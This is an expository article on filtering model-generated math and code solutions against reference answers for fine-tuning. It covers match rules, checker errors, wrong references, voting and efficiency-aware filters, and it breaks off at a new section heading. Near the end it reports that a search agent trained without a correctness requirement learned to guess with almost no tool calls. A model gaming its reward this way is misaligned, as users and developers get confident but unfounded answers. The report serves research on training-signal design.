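# Filtering Synthetic Solutions Against Reference Answers: Why It Works on Easy Problems and Weakens on Hard Ones

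## How generated solutions are filtered against a reference answer

Language models learn to solve mathematics and programming problems partly from worked examples. People write these slowly. A language model can write hundreds of thousands of them, but many will contain mistakes, and checking each one by hand would take too long. Many problems, however, already come with a reference answer, such as a number at the back of a textbook, or a set of tests that any correct program passes. Developers have a model write several solutions to each of these problems, compare each final answer with the reference answer or run each program on the tests, and train only on the solutions that pass.

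The *reference answer*, which many papers call the gold answer, is the result stored with the problem. Some datasets also supply a *reference solution*, which is a full worked solution or program, but the basic method compares only end results.

### From a problem set to a training set

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) describe a simple version of this filtering in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. A model, the *generator*, attempted each of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with numerical reference answers, *k* = 100 times. The attempts differ because a language model picks each token (a word or a piece of one) at random, weighted by probability. The temperature setting, here 0.7, controls how often it picks an unlikely token. Each attempt consists of a *reasoning trace*, the step-by-step text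 before the final answer, and the answer itself.

GSM8K solutions end with a fixed marker and a number, so a line of code can extract the answer. A *match rule* then determines whether the generated solution agrees with the reference. For GSM8K, the rule can be a simple check that two numbers are equal. For a program, it involves running the code against the test cases. Yuan and colleagues also re-ran each solution's arithmetic in Python and dropped any solution with a false calculation, regardless of its final answer.

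Solutions that pass the filter often repeat one another. Yuan and colleagues therefore reduced each trace to its list of equations and kept one trace per distinct list. They counted 3 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 3 = 7 as different because they wanted the trained model to see that the order can change. When LLaMA-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, generated 100 attempts per problem, an average of 53.3 were correct, but only 5.25 of those were distinct. Ni, Inala and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Math Reasoning from Self-Sampled Correct and Partially-Correct Solutions*, used short Python programs as solutions. In early trials, they found that performance fell badly when they kept trivial variants, such as a program with an unnecessary multiplication by 1.0.

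What remains becomes training material for the *student*, which may be the generator itself or another model. The usual method is *supervised fine-tuning*: further training of an existing model on pairs of a problem *x* and a target text *y*, with the parameters adjusted to make the target more probable. The quantity to minimise is

−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where yₜ is the *t*-th token of the solution. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, write the filtered version by multiplying each solution's log-probability by a reward of 1 if it matches and 0 if it does not. A discarded solution therefore contributes exactly nothing. The student gets no signal that it was wrong. Developers can then use the student as the next generator and go round again; Singh and colleagues did so for a few rounds, each time fine-tuning the original base model afresh so that it would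 not drift too far.

The filtering step depends on ground-truth outputs to compare solutions with, as *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) points out, so the method is used more in mathematics and code than in essay writing.

The *solve rate* of a problem is the share of a generator's attempts that reach the reference answer, and *difficulty* here means a low solve rate. Singh and colleagues sorted problems into four bands by the base model's solve rate: "easy" (at least 75%), "medium" (50% to 75%), "hard" (25% to 50%) and "very hard" (below 25%). Difficulty in this sense depends on the generator as well as the problem. On the same GSM8K problems, LLaMA-7B was right 53.3% of the time and the larger LLaMA-33B was right 88.7% of the time. Both had already trained on those problems, and Yuan and colleagues suspect that the larger model had largely memorised the human solutions,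 so a high solve rate can also overstate a model's ability.

### Why the name "rejection sampling" only half fits

Researchers call the procedure *rejection sampling*, a term from statistics. There, it produces random draws from a target distribution *q* when one can only draw from another distribution *p*, the proposal. It requires a constant *M* such that q(y) ≤ M·p(y) for every *y*. The method draws *y* from *p* and accepts it with probability q(y) / (M·p(y)), so the accepted draws follow *q* exactly. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) applies this statistical method to language models, with a target that favours responses with high reward scores.

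The filter can be written as rejection sampling, even though it uses no random number *u* and has no explicit target. Let *p* be the generator's distribution over solutions to one problem, and let *Z* be the solve rate. Take the target *q* to be *p* restricted to solutions that match the reference answer, so that q(y) = p(y)/Z for a match and 0 otherwise. With M = 1/Z, the acceptance probability is 1 for every match and 0 for everything else, which is the filter. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) derives a slightly more general form, in which the acceptance probability is the chance that a given trace leads to the reference answer. That chance is close to 0 or 1 because a finished trace almost completely determines the answer.

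So for a single problem, before anyone removes duplicates, the two procedures are the same. But a statistician chooses the target *q* for its properties, whereas the filter's target is whatever the generator tends to write, with the wrong answers removed. If the generator reaches the right answer by a clumsy method twice as often as by a neat one, the kept solutions will show the same two-to-one ratio. The procedures also differ when solutions to many problems are pooled. Yao and colleagues note that a fixed number of attempts per problem fills the training set with solutions to the easy ones. Singh and colleagues countered this by keeping at most 10 solutions per problem, out of 32 attempts on mathematics problems and 64 on programming problems. Harder problems also need more attempts for each kept solution. The average is 1/Z, which is 2 at a solve rate of 50% and 1,000 at a solve rate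 of 0.1%.

Here "rejection sampling" means drawing several solutions per problem and keeping only those that pass a check against the reference answer. Many papers also use the term for best-of-*n* selection, in which a developer draws *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest score. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns about this usage.

### From STaR to 2026

The method descends from expert iteration, a reinforcement-learning technique in which a model repeatedly learns to imitate the output of a stronger, slower search procedure. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied this loop to written reasoning. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, wrote one solution per problem, always choosing the most probable token. For the problems it failed, the researchers gave it the answer and let it try again. They kept the solutions with correct answers, retrained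 the original model on them and repeated the process until performance levelled off. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the final model scored 72.5%, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

Yuan and colleagues sampled a hundred random solutions to each problem instead of generating one, and called the method rejection-sampling fine-tuning. LLaMA-7B solved 35.9% of GSM8K's test problems after ordinary fine-tuning on human solutions, 41.7% with the new method, and 49.3% when they pooled solutions from four generators. Later in 2023, Singh and colleagues brought back the repeated rounds in a method they called ReST-EM. They used Google's PaLM 2 models and harder problems, drawn from competition mathematics and programming exercises.

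By 2025, companies were using the filter in large-scale training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes how the developers took a model partway through reinforcement learning, sampled multiple responses per prompt and kept only the correct ones, about 600,000. Where fixed rules could not compare answers, they had a second model, DeepSeek-V3, judge the model's answer against the reference answer. They also discarded traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs, to make the data more readable. Alibaba followed the same overall recipe for its larger Qwen 3 models, as did Xiaomi for MiMo 7B, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reported that training only on positively rewarded samples was competitive with GRPO and PPO, two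 more elaborate reinforcement-learning algorithms.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) used the same core method in *OpenSearch-VL* to train agents that answer questions about images by searching the web and using tools such as cropping and text recognition. They first discarded questions that a fixed model could answer without tools or with a single image search. Claude Opus 4.6 then made five independent attempts at each remaining question. GPT-4o compared each final answer with the reference answer, and attempts that disagreed were discarded. A second judge, GPT-5.4, read the remaining attempts and rejected those with poor tool use, useless repetition or reasoning that did not fit what the tools had returned. This second check was useful because a matching answer does not guarantee sound reasoning. The 36,592 attempts that passed both checks, averaging 6.3 rounds of tool use, became the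 student's fine-tuning data. In November 2026, *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* still used a variant of Yuan and colleagues' method as a baseline for a newer technique.

### The argument for filtering

Zelikman and colleagues filter solutions because they assume that traces leading to correct answers are of better quality than traces leading to incorrect ones. The case for training only on traces whose answers match the reference depends on four premises.

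1. The match rule keeps correct solutions. When it discards one, that is a *false rejection*.
2. The match rule removes unsound solutions. When it keeps a solution whose reasoning is wrong, that is a *false acceptance*.
3. Enough solutions survive on the problems that matter.
4. The discarded solutions are worth less for training than the kept ones.

Either premise can fail on its own. Filtering is of little use if no solutions survive on the problems the student most needs to learn, even with a perfect match rule, or if many survive but half of them are nonsense.

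An easy problem shows why the argument is appealing. Weng earns $12 an hour for babysitting, and yesterday she babysat for 50 minutes. How much did she earn? The reference answer is 10. In the table, solutions 1 to 5 are real samples published by Yuan and colleagues, and solutions 6 to 8 are invented examples of what else a generator might plausibly write.

| Solution | Calculation | Answer | Outcome |
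|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 ÷ 60 = 0.2; 0.2 × 50 = 10 | 10 | kept |
| 2 | 12 ÷ 60 = 0.2; 50 × 0.2 = 10 | 10 | kept |
| 3 | 50 ÷ 60 = 0.8333; 12 × 0.8333 = 10 | 10 | kept |
| 4 | 12 × 50 ÷ 60 = 10 | 10 | kept |
| 5 | 12 × (50 ÷ 60) = 10 | 10 | kept |
| 6 | Same equation as solution 4, other wording | 10 | removed as a duplicate |
| 7 | 12 × 50 = 600 | 600 | discarded |
| 8 | 12 × 0.50 = 6 | 6 | discarded |

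The match rule keeps correct solutions here because every valid method ends in the same short whole number. It also rejects solution 7, which treats an hourly wage as a wage per minute, and solution 8, which reads 50 minutes as 0.50 of an hour. Both give answers far from 10. An error seldom produces the right answer because so many wrong numbers are possible, but a generator that subtracted 50 from 60 would also get 10. The filter also kept solution 1, whose text calls the 20 cents a rate "an hour" when it is a rate per minute, because the slip did not affect the result.

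Six of the eight attempts reach the reference answer, a solve rate of 75%, which is at the lower edge of Singh and colleagues' "easy" band. At that rate, the chance that all eight attempts would miss, leaving the problem with no solution to train on, is about 1 in 65,000. Fine-tuning on the two discarded attempts would make the student more likely to confuse units, and they contain no useful step that the kept solutions lack.

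The same table in Yuan and colleagues' paper includes a longer problem about enrolment in a German class, with 19 as the answer. The second solution counts a quarter of all 16 students as dropouts instead of a quarter of the 8 newcomers, then omits two others who left. These errors cancel, so it still reaches 19. The third solution adds 10 nonexistent students and also reaches 19. The filter accepted both solutions, even though the problem only involves grade-school arithmetic.

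### Measuring what the filter is worth

The premises behind filtering are plausible, but whether a student learns more from filtered solutions has to be measured. The *value of the filter* is the accuracy of a student trained on filtered solutions minus the accuracy of an identical student trained on unfiltered ones, both measured on problems that neither student saw in training. This definition doesn't specify how many unfiltered solutions the second student should get, and there are two defensible choices.

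Suppose a generator writes 10,000 solutions and 2,000 of them match the reference answer. A comparison at *the same number of generated solutions* trains one student on the 2,000 matching solutions and another on all 10,000. This is the practical comparison for a developer who already has the samples and is deciding whether to discard most of them. A comparison at *the same number of training examples* trains the second student on a random 2,000 of the 10,000 instead, of which about 400 will match. Because the two training sets are the same size, this comparison isolates whether training on a matching solution helps more than training on an average one. A filter can win the second comparison and lose the first if the 8,000 non-matching solutions help the student more as extra training data than their errors hurt it. The two comparisons differ more at lower solve rates, because the filter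 discards a larger share of the solutions.

The first basis, a fixed pool of samples, matters because sampling takes so much compute. Yuan and colleagues estimate that drawing 100 solutions per GSM8K problem from a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 10 GPU-hours, against 0.6 for ordinary fine-tuning. They also used a fixed pool to test a different filter, duplicate removal, comparing roughly 47,000 distinct solutions with 400,000 that included repeats. Training on the smaller set gave better results for three of four models, by 0.8 to 2.2 points, and worse results for LLaMA-7B, by 1.9. Singh and colleagues used the second basis, equal training-set size, to test whether model-written solutions beat human ones. For about 5,000 problems, they trained one student on a single human solution to each and another on a single matching model-written solution. The student trained on model-written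 solutions did better, and because the sets were the same size, quantity could not explain the difference.

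## What counts as matching the reference

The first premise is that the match rule keeps correct solutions. This is easy with Weng's babysitting money, because the answer is 10 and there are few ways to write 10. But an answer can also be a fraction, a set of intervals, a database query or a whole program, and then software has to decide whether two answers that look different are equivalent. Developers use six main kinds of match rule, listed here roughly from strictest to loosest.

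| Match rule | Rightly accepts | Can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | "10" for "10" | rejects "10." because of the full stop |
| Identical answer after normalising the format | "$1,000" for "1000" | rejects 12/36 for 1/3 |
| Symbolic equivalence | 0.5 for 1/2, or (x + 1)² for x² + 2x + 1 | rejects "2 < x < 5" for the interval (2, 5) |
| Same result when run | two differently written database queries that return the same rows | accepts "age > 30" for "age ≥ 30" if nobody in the database is exactly 30 |
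| Passing a set of tests | a sorting program that uses a different algorithm from the reference | accepts a sorting program that crashes on an empty list, if no test includes one |
| A language model's judgment | "the Big Apple" for "New York City" | accepts "x = 3" when the reference is "x = 3 or x = −3" |

### How the rules work

Requiring identical text can reject correct final answers that are merely written differently. Applied to whole solutions, it would keep at most one of the five correct solutions to the babysitting problem. Normalising removes spaces, currency signs, thousands separators and the like before the comparison. A symbolic check parses both answers as algebra and counts them as a match if their difference simplifies to zero.

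Many checkers also allow a small numerical difference to account for rounding, but this can let through wrong answers to counting problems, where being off by one is an error. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested a checker that accepted any number within 0.01% of the reference. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer when it was 10,000 or more, because 1 is exactly 0.01% of 10,000.

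Queries and programs must be run before their results can be compared. Lu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *OptMATH*, applied this idea to optimisation problems, such as finding the cheapest delivery schedule. They started from a mathematical formulation, had a language model describe it in plain words, and had a second model turn the description back into a formulation. A solver then found the best achievable value for each formulation, and they kept the example only if the two values matched. Requiring identical formulations would be too strict, because one problem can have several valid ones.

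Equal values are only a proxy for equivalence, though. If a bakery always runs out of flour before it runs out of oven time, a formulation that leaves out the limit on oven time gives the same maximum profit. Still, the proxy seems to work well. A manual analysis found that 99.6% of the examples the filter kept were equivalent. Lu and colleagues also built a benchmark of hard problems from the rejected examples, after further filtering, so some of the rejected problems must have been sound. The problem descriptions in this benchmark were 2.9 times as long as those in an easier existing one.

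Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used an even looser rule in *ExeSQL*, keeping any query that ran without an error. They were training a model to write queries for PostgreSQL, MySQL and Oracle, database systems that each have their own dialect of the query language SQL and few reference queries. The rule catches bad syntax, but a query that lists every customer would pass even if the question asked how many there were.

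A set of tests is stricter than that, but it covers only the inputs someone thought to include. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the original tests for MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, accepted 15.3% of the model-written programs that a larger set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the larger set had also rejected correct programs.

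A language model can judge answers that no fixed rule can handle, but it accepts some wrong answers and rejects some correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one such judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based checker on the same problems accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones.

How much damage a loose judge does depends on the solve rate. If *Z* is the true solve rate, *a* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and *r* the share of correct answers that it rejects, then the share of kept solutions with a correct answer is

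Z(1 − r) / [Z(1 − r) + (1 − Z)a].

With the judge's error rates on MATH-500, this comes to 88% for a problem with a solve rate of 75%, but only 22% for one with a solve rate of 10%. The second figure is lower because there are many more wrong answers to accept, even though the judge's error rates are the same. A rule that never accepts a wrong answer keeps them out of the training set at any solve rate, which is a good reason to tolerate some false rejections.

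### How correct answers get discarded

Rule-based checkers discard many correct answers, particularly outside mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the mathematics answers these checkers accept are correct. The checkers accept an average of 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% on general science questions.

Many of the failures have trivial causes. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that could not change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or a line break, and tested four checkers on them. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of them used the same software library with different settings, yet disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs of reference answer and rewrite. With the library's default settings, 93% of the failures came from whitespace and punctuation, and a developer could fix those in an afternoon.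 The figures show where checkers fail, but they don't estimate how many solutions a developer would lose, because real models don't produce all these rewrites equally often.

The best-known figure for real solutions comes from Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*. They had a 7-billion-parameter model attempt each problem in a large mathematics collection four times, then had two language models re-mark the 226,000 answers that a widely used rule-based checker had rejected. Both models marked the same 38.5% as correct. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and disagreed with only one.

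This number is the share of rejections that are mistaken, not the share of correct answers that are rejected. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are correct, and a checker rejects 5% of the correct answers and all of the wrong ones. Then 45 of its 145 rejections, or 31%, are mistaken. A high share of mistaken rejections can therefore come from a fairly good checker and a strong generator.

Xu and colleagues found that the most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. Units cause similar trouble. Although 50 cm and 0.5 m are the same length, a checker that ignores units or cannot convert them will compare 50 with 0.5.

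Some problems also have more than one correct answer. If the task is to find positive whole numbers satisfying x² − 2y² = 1, (3, 2) and (17, 12) both work, but the reference will probably list only one pair. The checker should therefore substitute the numbers into the equation instead of comparing them with the reference. Even when a reference lists every answer, software may mishandle it. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that Math-Verify, a popular checker, can fail on problems with several answers, and that parsing a reference answer can alter the expression before any comparison.

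Rule-based checkers reject more correct answers when the answers don't follow a standard format. *General-Reasoner* (2025) compared two checkers on 50,000 answers from a range of subjects, all of which Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. The rule-based checker accepted only 22.2% of them and did worst on lists and free text. A checker built on a language model accepted 78.7%.

Language-model judges can also be too strict. Singh, Su and Howard (2026), in *Synthetic Contrastive Reasoning for Multi-Table Q&A*, filtered solutions to questions about database tables. Because a valid answer may use a different name for the same thing, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash compare each answer with the reference instead of relying on text comparison. In an audit of 57 of its judgments, they counted eight false rejections and one false acceptance. They find this reassuring because a strict judge shrinks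 the training set without contaminating it. But they also report the judge's precision as 70.37% on positive judgments and 96.67% on negative ones, which by the usual definition would mean eight false acceptances and one false rejection. The percentages fit their count only if they are the shares of correct and incorrect answers that the judge classified correctly. This discrepancy makes the audit weaker evidence that the judge errs toward strictness.

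One compromise is to run a rule first and have a model check only the answers that the rule rejects. Xu and colleagues trained a small model to do this when supplying rewards in reinforcement learning, and reported better results than with the rule alone. This method recovers correct answers with little compute, but almost every wrong answer still reaches the model, so the model's false acceptances remain. Gupta and Joshi point out that Xu and colleagues give no rate for them.

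False rejections tend to cluster on particular problems, so a developer can't count on making up for them by drawing more samples. When the reference is an interval and the generator usually writes its answers as inequalities, the checker may reject every correct attempt at that problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures across eight attempts at the same problem, though they note that shared difficulty may explain part of it.

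This can remove whole problems from the training set. Xu and colleagues trained models on 5,000 questions chosen for their low solve rates, with eight attempts at each. Early in training, the rule-based checker found no correct attempt for about 50% of the questions, compared with 35% for the language-model judges. So for roughly 15% of the questions, the generator had succeeded at least once, but a filter using the rule-based checker would have discarded every correct attempt.

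### Why harder problems are harder to check

The answer to a grade-school problem is usually a number, while more advanced problems often require an expression, a function, a construction or a proof. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes how the Russian company Yandex extracted about 78 million competition-level problems from web pages to build a training set for its model. Only half, about 39 million, required computing something. The rest required a proof, a construction or a decision about whether something exists, and Yandex sent those to separate pipelines.

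*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found that rule-based graders mark some correct physics answers wrong because the answers follow a different convention from the reference. Proofs are harder to match because they have no short answer to compare. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a verifier that rejected a valid proof for skipping a routine derivation. It rejected another for building the Borel sets, a standard family of sets of real numbers, from closed intervals instead of open ones, although both give the same family.

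A language-model verifier that Gupta and Joshi discuss rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter. But that verifier had no reference answer. Checking against a reference answer is easier, and according to the survey, it is still a hypothesis that errors in this kind of checking also rise with difficulty.

Some evidence suggests that harder problems don't always have answers that are harder to check. Xu and colleagues found the highest rate of mistaken rejections, over 50%, in CN_K12, a collection of Chinese school problems. Every answer in the AIME, a difficult American competition for school students, is a whole number from 0 to 999, about as easy to compare as Weng's $10. How hard an answer is to check depends on its type. Difficulty matters because harder subjects use more of the awkward types, unless someone has written the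 problems to avoid them.

Developers often leave out problems that a rule cannot check, but Xu and colleagues found that models trained on easily checked questions did poorly on questions whose answers were hard to check.

### When the reference is wrong

So far we have assumed that the reference answer is correct. When it is wrong, the filter discards every correct solution and keeps only those that reach the same wrong answer.

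Wrong references are common enough to matter, even in carefully built collections. *HLE-Verified* (2026) rechecked Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, and revised the faulty items. The measured accuracy of eight leading models rose by 7 to 10 points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on the items with a faulty problem or answer. Many of the models' answers to those items had been correct but marked wrong.

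References computed by a program can still be wrong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examined a set of 300 tax calculations whose reference program had left out the rule that one line cannot fall below zero. Restoring that rule changed 27 of the 300 answers.

Singh, Su and Howard used GPT-5 to check whether 2,258 reference queries in BIRD, a database benchmark, correctly answered their questions. It accepted only 45.4% of them. People then rechecked 15 of the accepted queries and 15 of the rejected ones, and disagreed with two acceptances and seven rejections. Applying those proportions to the whole set suggests that about 65% of the reference queries were sound and about a third were wrong or doubtful, though this is a rough estimate because the sample was only 30 queries.

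A wrong reference answer usually makes a problem look hard. If a generator solves a problem correctly every time but the stored answer is wrong, its measured solve rate is zero. Problems with wrong references therefore end up in the "very hard" band with problems that really are difficult.

*SPARQ* (Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in model-written problems. Starting from 7,500 competition problems, one model wrote 320,000 new ones with intended answers, and a smaller model attempted each of them 16 times. Most of the new problems were never solved. The researchers kept those with a solve rate between 0.1 and 0.9, or 2 to 14 successes out of 16. They estimated how many problems were valid by having Gemini 2.5 Flash solve them and checking whether Gemini's answer agreed with the intended one. The lower the solve rate, the more often the two answers disagreed.

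Part of that trend may be measurement error, since Gemini presumably also makes more mistakes on harder problems, and each mistake would count against a valid problem. But some of the trend is probably real, because a model that invents a hard problem also has to solve it to supply the answer.

The harder problems were still useful for training despite their bad references. Havrilla and colleagues built training sets of equal size, up to about 32,000 problems with one matching solution each. At the largest size, the student trained on problems with an average solve rate of 0.2 scored over 2.5 points higher on competition mathematics than the one trained on problems with an average of 0.8. Fine-tuning seems to tolerate a moderate number of wrong references if the problems are more instructive. The lower limit on the solve rate probably helped by removing the problems that the smaller model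 solved at most once.

### References made by a vote

When a problem has no known answer, developers can have a model solve it several times and use the most common answer as the reference. *X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) built an entire programming training set this way. One model wrote the tasks, others wrote several candidate programs for each, and the researchers ran all the programs on the same inputs. The most common output for each input became the expected output of a test. The program that did best on these tests, with harder tests weighted more heavily, became the reference solution if it also did well on held-out tests.

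On existing competition problems with known outputs, voting among eight programs gave the right output 94.7% of the time. In a human audit of 150 invented tasks, only 87.3% of the voted outputs were accurate. In the same audit, 90.0% of the tasks were well defined, and 87.3% of the reference solutions were correct even after two rounds of checking.

Wu and colleagues had also dropped 36.9% of their tasks because GPT-5 never passed the tests. They reasoned that if such a strong model failed every time, the task was probably ambiguous or incomplete. That is plausible for many of them, but the rule would also drop any valid task that was too hard for GPT-5.

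The Yandex team used a simpler vote. For each of 29 million mathematics problems, a model wrote eight solutions and a second model extracted the final answers. If at least half of the solutions gave the same answer, the team kept those solutions; otherwise it discarded the problem. Together with filters for language, duplicates and programming tasks, the vote removed about 97% of the problems and left about a million.

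Some of the web pages had included answers, and the developers tried using those as references instead. Rejecting solutions that disagreed with them made the trained model worse. Many of the disagreements came from errors in extracting the text, such as a missing condition in the problem, so the filter had been discarding correct solutions. A vote can therefore be a better reference than a printed answer if the text was extracted badly enough.

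But a vote favours easy problems much more strongly than a known answer does. One success in eight attempts is enough to keep a problem when the answer is known, while a vote needs the correct answer to come up at least four times. The table gives the chance of meeting each requirement at different solve rates, treating the attempts as independent and ignoring ties.

| Solve rate | At least 1 of 8 correct (known answer) | At least 4 of 8 correct (vote) |
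|---|---|---|
| 75% | over 99.9% | 97% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 64% |
| 25% | 90% | 11% |
| 10% | 57% | 0.5% |

At a solve rate of 10%, checking against a known answer keeps more than half of the problems, while the vote keeps one in 200. The Yandex developers had selected competition-level problems, and the vote removed most of the ones their generator rarely solved. They tried thresholds of 0.375, 0.5 and 0.75, and the choice made little difference to the trained model. Even the lowest threshold requires three matching answers out of eight, which happens about 4% of the time at a solve rate of 10%.

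When a hard problem survives a vote, the winning answer is also less trustworthy. Suppose 60% of attempts at a problem make the same mistake and give the same wrong answer. That answer has an 83% chance of reaching the threshold of four. If it does, the filter keeps the wrong solutions and discards the correct ones. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the most common answer was wrong for 25.85% of MATH-500 problems and 73.33% of 2024 AIME problems.

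## Different solutions that are as efficient as the reference

For some problems, such as finding the shortest route through a maze, the solution is itself the answer, so the reference is a route rather than a final number. A generator may find a different route of the same length. Requiring an exact match with the reference would discard that route, but accepting any route to the exit would also keep long detours. A more sensible filter keeps any route that reaches the exit and is no longer than the reference.

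### What counts as equally efficient

Let *R* be the reference solution and c(y) the cost of a generated solution *y*, by whatever measure the developer has chosen: the number of moves in a route, say, or the running time of a program. The filter keeps *y* if

y is valid and c(y) ≤ c(R).

A solution that passes and differs from *R* is an *equal-cost alternative*. The validity check has to be separate from the cost check, because a route that goes through a wall can also be short. Occasionally a solution passes with a lower cost than *R*. This can't happen if *R* is optimal and the validity check is correct, so the developer has found either a better reference or a bug in the validity check.

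Suppose the task is to walk from the bottom-left corner to the top-right corner of a two-by-two grid of city blocks, and the reference route is right, right, up, up. The table shows three invented attempts.

| Generated route | Length of reasoning | Moves | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, up, right, up | 900 tokens | 4 | equal-cost alternative |
| right, right, up, left, up, right | 30 tokens | 6 | correct but inefficient |
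| right, right, up | 20 tokens | 3 | invalid, because it stops short of the destination |

The length of the reasoning does not affect the verdict. The model wrote very little before proposing the six-move detour and a great deal before finding a four-move route. Some developers do want shorter reasoning, but the amount of reasoning needed to find a solution is separate from the number of moves in it.

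Published scores are often looser or stricter than the equal-cost rule. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) scores model-written action plans in two ways. One score checks that the first four actions can be carried out and leave the goal reachable, so four pointless actions can pass. The other checks that the first four actions are identical to those of the reference, so an equally short plan that does the same things in a different order fails.

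### Counting routes on a grid

On a grid of *n* by *n* blocks, every shortest route consists of *n* moves right and *n* moves up, in some order. The number of such routes is the number of ways to choose which *n* of the 2*n* moves go right:

C(2n, n) = (2n)! / (n!)².

A solver that picks one of these routes uniformly at random is always correct, but it reproduces the reference route with probability 1/C(2n, n).

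| Grid | Shortest routes | Chance that one attempt matches the reference | Chance of at least one match in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 2 | 6 | 1/6 (17%) | over 99.9% |
| 5 by 5 | 252 | 1/252 (0.4%) | 33% |
| 10 by 10 | 184,756 | 1/184,756 (0.0005%) | 0.05% |

On larger grids, each extra block per side multiplies the number of routes by almost four, so exact match soon rejects nearly every route. If any route of 2*n* moves is accepted, the perfect solver again scores 100% on every grid. Exact match would also overstate difficulty, since even the 2-by-2 grid would count as "very hard" in the bands that Singh and colleagues used. The few routes it keeps are copies of one the developer already had, so only the reasoning that led to them could be new.

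Real solvers don't choose uniformly among equally efficient solutions, and exact match works better when the solver has learned how the references break ties. *Beyond A\** (Lehnert et al., 2024) trained small models on the output of A-star, a search algorithm that finds shortest routes. When the algorithm broke ties by a fixed rule, the models learned the rule. Those that wrote out the search before the route reproduced thousands of tokens without error on more than 90% of test mazes.

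But a generator that has never seen the references can't learn such a convention, and a convention may not settle every tie. Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (*Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, 2026) trained image and video models to draw routes on small maps. When several routes were equally short, they used one with the fewest turns as the reference. On an empty square grid, this rule still leaves two routes, all the way right and then up, or the reverse. They accepted any shortest route when scoring the models.

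### Filters that take cost into account

Lehnert and colleagues also used optimality to build a training set. They wanted a model that searched less but still found optimal plans for Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares. They first trained a model with 45 million parameters on A-star searches that broke ties at random, so that it learned to search in varied ways. The model then generated 32 searches for each training puzzle. The researchers replaced the original search with the shortest one that ended in an optimal plan, if that one was shorter than the original. They fine-tuned the model on the resulting set and repeated the process twice.

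The final model, Searchformer, produced searches 26.8% shorter on average than A-star's when it found an optimal plan. The share of 200 test puzzles solved optimally at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.8% to 93.7%. That gain of about six puzzles could be chance, but the searches clearly became shorter without making the plans worse. A filter that kept the shortest search regardless of plan quality might have trained the model to stop early with a poor plan.

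Ni and colleagues kept a generated program only if it had no more lines than the reference program. This limit excludes padded programs, as intended, but it also excludes a sound program that takes two lines to do what the reference does in one. Line count is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to whether one method is better than another.

Ni and colleagues also compared ways of training on several correct programs for the same problem. One method adds up the usual losses, −Σ log p(y | x), which gives each kept program equal weight. Another maximises the total probability of all the kept programs, with the loss −log Σ p(y | x), which weights each program by the probability the model already gives it. If the model gives one program a probability of 0.6 and another 0.2, the first gets three times the weight, the gap between them widens, and the model may end up writing only the first.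 The plain sum worked best in their experiments.

On GSM8K, a model trained on one reference program per problem solved 35.5% of problems in at least one of 100 attempts. Training on several solutions per problem raised this to 44.5%, although 3.0 points of the gain came from including partially correct programs. This is a good reason to keep alternative solutions that are as efficient as the reference.

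Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SlimSearcher*, applied a cost measure to agents that answer questions by searching the web. Their references are only answers, so there is no reference search to compare with. Instead, they compared each successful attempt with the cheapest successful attempt at the same question. If an attempt makes *C* tool calls and the cheapest makes C_min, its excess is δ = (C − C_min)/C_min and its score is

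2e^(−δ) / (e^(−δ) + 1).

The attempt that makes the fewest calls scores 1, and one that makes twice as many calls scores 0.54. This score was multiplied by a similar score for the number of tokens, and the attempt with the highest product was kept.

Xie and colleagues compared this filter with ordinary rejection sampling, which keeps correct attempts regardless of efficiency. On four benchmarks, the student trained on the efficient attempts used 1% to 6% fewer rounds of tool calls. Its accuracy was 1.0 to 2.4 points higher on three of them and 0.3 points lower on the fourth. But it wrote more tokens on three of the four, so the filter alone saved little. The larger reductions they report, 17% to 58% fewer rounds, came after further reinforcement learning with the same scores as rewards.

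Their experiments also show why correctness has to come first. When they removed the correctness requirement during reinforcement learning, accuracy on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, was 13.6%, compared with 69.9% for the full method. The model had learned to guess because guessing took the least effort, and it averaged 0.07 rounds of tool calls per question.

### Running time as a cost

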